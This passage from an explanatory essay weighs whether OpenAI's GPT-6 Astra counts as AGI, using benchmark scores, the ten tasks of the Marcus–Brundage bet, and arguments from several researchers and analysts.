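For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace test, it relied on earlier GPT models. This is fairly safe for the imitation game, since Astra could probably play a persona at least as well as GPT-4.5 did. The Lovelace test asks whether a machine can create something that its designers can't explain from its design. The test made more sense for programs with handwritten rules. The designers of a neural network can rarely trace how it produced a particular sentence, so someone applying the test strictly might pass almost every language model, while a sceptic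 might reject the test.

The society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Several tests on its list are hard to give to a language model. The coffee test and the robot student test require a body, and the robot student test would also take years. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine has to pass any test that examiners can build from the objects in a room, and its developers know the objects but not the test. The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test does not require a body. It generates interactive environments automatically and adjusts to the speed and ability of the test-taker.

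The society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do together. The unified-system requirement matters here too, because a company's best results may come from several models, and customers can use only the ones it has released.

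### Scores on mathematics, computer use and office work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | What the AI has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Complete tasks on a desktop computer, with partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% | Not given | 70.2% |
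| Agents' Last Exam | Finish demanding professional tasks on a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | Not given | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out business processes in office software | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |

Astra did almost perfectly on mathematics that most graduates could not begin, but scored only 41.4% on routine business processes. OpenAI's results don't include human scores for any of the four benchmarks, so they don't show whether Astra is better or worse than an office worker. GPT-5.6 Sol scored less than half as much as Astra on business processes, which shows rapid improvement. Astra was also faster, taking about 40 minutes per OSWorld task compared with about 75 for Sol.

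Comparable scores for newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are hard to find, and FrontierMath Tier 4 has little room left to show improvement.

Indexes that combine many benchmarks disagreed about whether Astra was the best model available. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gave it 61 points on its Intelligence Index, level with Sol and five points below Fable 5.1. On Epoch AI's index, Astra led with 166, against 164 for Fable 5.1 and 162 for Sol. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch result, reporting that Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

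These figures make it harder to argue that AGI arrived with Astra in particular. If Astra qualifies because of its overall ability, Fable 5.1 probably does too. Anyone who wants to exclude Fable 5.1 would have to point to something Astra did much better, such as mathematics or AutomationBench, and explain why that ability marks the threshold.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some independent researchers and benchmark creators thought the record scores depended too much on prompt optimisation. The harness certainly mattered on ARC-AGI-3, but it explains the gains elsewhere less well, since Astra beat its predecessor on very different kinds of tests.

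OpenAI's launch results don't include a GDPval score, so they provide little evidence of whether GPT-6 Astra meets the definition of AGI in the company's charter. Even a complete set of scores might not have settled the question. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told ACS, an Australian computing society, that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

### The Marcus–Brundage bet

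In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of tasks from a bet he had made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected fast progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks and the two men's agreement that doing eight of them would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

No judges have ruled on any task, so the last column below is an estimate from the public evidence.

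| Task | Standard | Can AI do it in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a new mainstream film, follow the twists, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and answer questions about the characters | Ordinary adult | Unclear |
| Read a new mainstream novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult | Probably |
| Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times length and quality, without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Probably |
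| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult | Arguably |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Probably |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by talking to a non-expert | Expert | Unclear |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books with little or no human involvement | Leading human | No convincing example |
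| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Leading human | No convincing example |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement | Leading human | Arguably |
| Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form a computer can check | Leading human | Very probably |

The evidence is strongest for the last task, which Marcus and Brundage relaxed after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI has to formalize proofs from 20 papers in different areas and get all 20 right, but the proofs may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or that take limited extra reading to add. Astra's work on the Navier–Stokes proof suggests that this is well within reach.

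Invented legal cases are now fairly easy to prevent, because software can look up every citation before a brief goes out. Length is no longer the obstacle to handling novels. Astra scored 96.3% on OpenAI's test of picking out the right item from among eight similar ones in texts of half a million to a million tokens (fragments of words), which is far longer than most novels. The test doesn't measure whether a model understands why a character lied, but current models can usually discuss that too.

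Whether Astra passes the video game task depends on what "almost any" covers. Astra learned ARC-AGI-3's turn-based games quickly but relied on pauses to play faster games. The programming task is hard to judge because it requires "bug-free" code, and code that passes every available test can still contain a bug.

Discovery is the most disputed case. OpenAI reports that Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved in over 80 years. These are important results on questions people had already posed, which is not quite what "paradigm-shifting" suggests. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is a stronger candidate, although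 a person guided the approach. The judges would also have to decide whether a mathematical result counts as a scientific discovery.

By this estimate, AI can probably do four of the tasks, and another four are debatable. Brundage would win today only if the judges ruled in his favor on all four debatable tasks.

### The terms, and who they favour

The bet runs until the end of 2027. If AI can do at least eight tasks, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both have promised to donate their stake either way, so the result mainly decides who picks the charity.

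At those odds, an ordinary gambler in Brundage's position would need to be about 91% sure of winning (20/22). In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. The odds don't indicate Marcus's confidence, because he and Brundage chose them to reflect Brundage's.

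Some of the terms are generous to AI. Marcus and Brundage will jointly choose the judges, who may take months and consult anyone they like. The judges will decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing power and ten person-weeks of work. A task can therefore count even if nobody has bothered to do it, which removes one of the main problems with Metaculus's weak AGI question. The tasks must not require ten completely separate systems, but developers may adapt a system to each task, on the grounds that people also need to see some films before they can write a great screenplay. The two men left out robotics because they didn't want the result to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware.

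Three of the ten tasks require AI to produce books, screenplays and discoveries good enough to win a major prize. If AI failed all three, it would score at most seven, which is below the pass mark, and Brundage would lose.

### Does the list describe superintelligence?

When the bet was announced, a reader objected that few people can write a Pulitzer-calibre book, an Oscar-calibre screenplay or a Nobel-calibre paper, so these tasks went well beyond AGI. The reader suggested that Marcus had got a good deal. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, repeated the objection in September 2026. It also pointed out that Marcus had helped to write *A Definition of AGI*, and accused him of changing the subject to a harder list of tasks.

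This is partly right, because an AI that did all ten tasks would have a range of talents that no person has ever had. But no task requires better work than the best people already produce, so the list is closer to strong AGI than to superintelligence. Four of the tasks are less demanding, since an ordinary adult could be expected to do them, and an AI can fail any two of the ten and still pass.

Marcus can also reply that he never hid how hard the list was. Its tasks come from two earlier essays, which proposed criteria for AGI and for intelligence equal to that of leading humans. Brundage, who was far more optimistic about AI, accepted them.

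Both sides tend to conclude more from the bet than its wording supports. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but not that anything less would show a lack of it. A system could fail to write a great novel and still be AGI by a lower standard, so the list alone can't refute Huang. Marcus's complaint that Huang never gave a definition doesn't depend on the list.

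### General already, or still missing something?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig think AGI arrived years before Astra. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language." He thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. A model trained to predict the next word has to learn not only grammar but also a great deal about the world, and users can then ask it about almost anything.

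The obvious objection is that language and general thought are separate in humans, since brain damage can take away someone's ability to speak or understand words and leave them able to do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division, and that they can use other software where they are weak. His argument explains well why these models can do so many kinds of task, but it doesn't show that they do each one well enough, which most definitions of AGI also require.

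Joscha Bach objects to how the models get their results. He wants them to learn more from less text, and he complains that they use vast amounts of computing power for even the simplest query. Better scores alone can't resolve his objection, because he would want to know how much text and computing power it took to achieve them.

Ben Goertzel has been using Astra and finds that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The speed is useful to him, but he doesn't count it as general intelligence. This is one experienced user's impression, and the results on prime numbers are some evidence against it, since number theorists had spent decades on the same problems. Goertzel could answer that improving a known bound takes great skill but not the kind of originality he means. His standard is also high, since many intelligent people have never had an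 idea that he couldn't have had.

Todd wrote early in 2026, before Astra, in response to people who thought Claude Code and GPT-5.3 were already AGI. He called such systems impressively general but worse than almost all humans at some mental tasks. His examples included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, navigating simple websites, running a vending machine while someone tries to scam it, and beating children at Pokémon. Some of these examples quickly became dated. Astra is far better at using websites, and by August AI could play Pokémon about as well as a typical ten-year-old. The vending machine example still seems to hold, judging by the AI that lost $62,000 running a shop in San Francisco.

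Todd also answers the common defence that the intelligence is already there and only needs the right software around it. He thinks some of the gaps are in the models themselves. He also argues that even if the defence were right, building that software is a large part of the challenge, and we don't have AGI until someone builds it. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores support both halves of this argument. Better software made an enormous difference and was quite easy to provide.

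His other, practical reason for withholding the name is that people may conclude AGI was never a big deal if they hear it is already here and see that life has barely changed. Todd expects a system that meets the stricter definitions to be far more disruptive, and he wants people to take the warning seriously.

Forrester prefers to use the term AGI now and grade how advanced a system is. In August 2025, it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. It judged Astra to have reached "competent" AGI, the lowest of its four stages, but "just barely". Astra wrote its own code libraries while playing unfamiliar games, but it lost what it had learned at the end of each run, and it can't build up shared understanding over months as a colleague does.

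Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria a year before it applied them. But a system can meet its lowest stage by being effective only "within a specific domain" and under close supervision, which sounds more like narrow AI than general AI. Someone could therefore accept Forrester's description of Astra and still reasonably choose not to call it general.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has pointed out that people disagree more about a vague destination as they get closer to it. A driver 500 miles from London doesn't need to know whether "London" means the outer suburbs or Trafalgar Square. When Deep Blue was the most famous AI, Agüera y Arcas, Bach and Todd could all have agreed that it wasn't AGI without finding out that they meant different things by the term.
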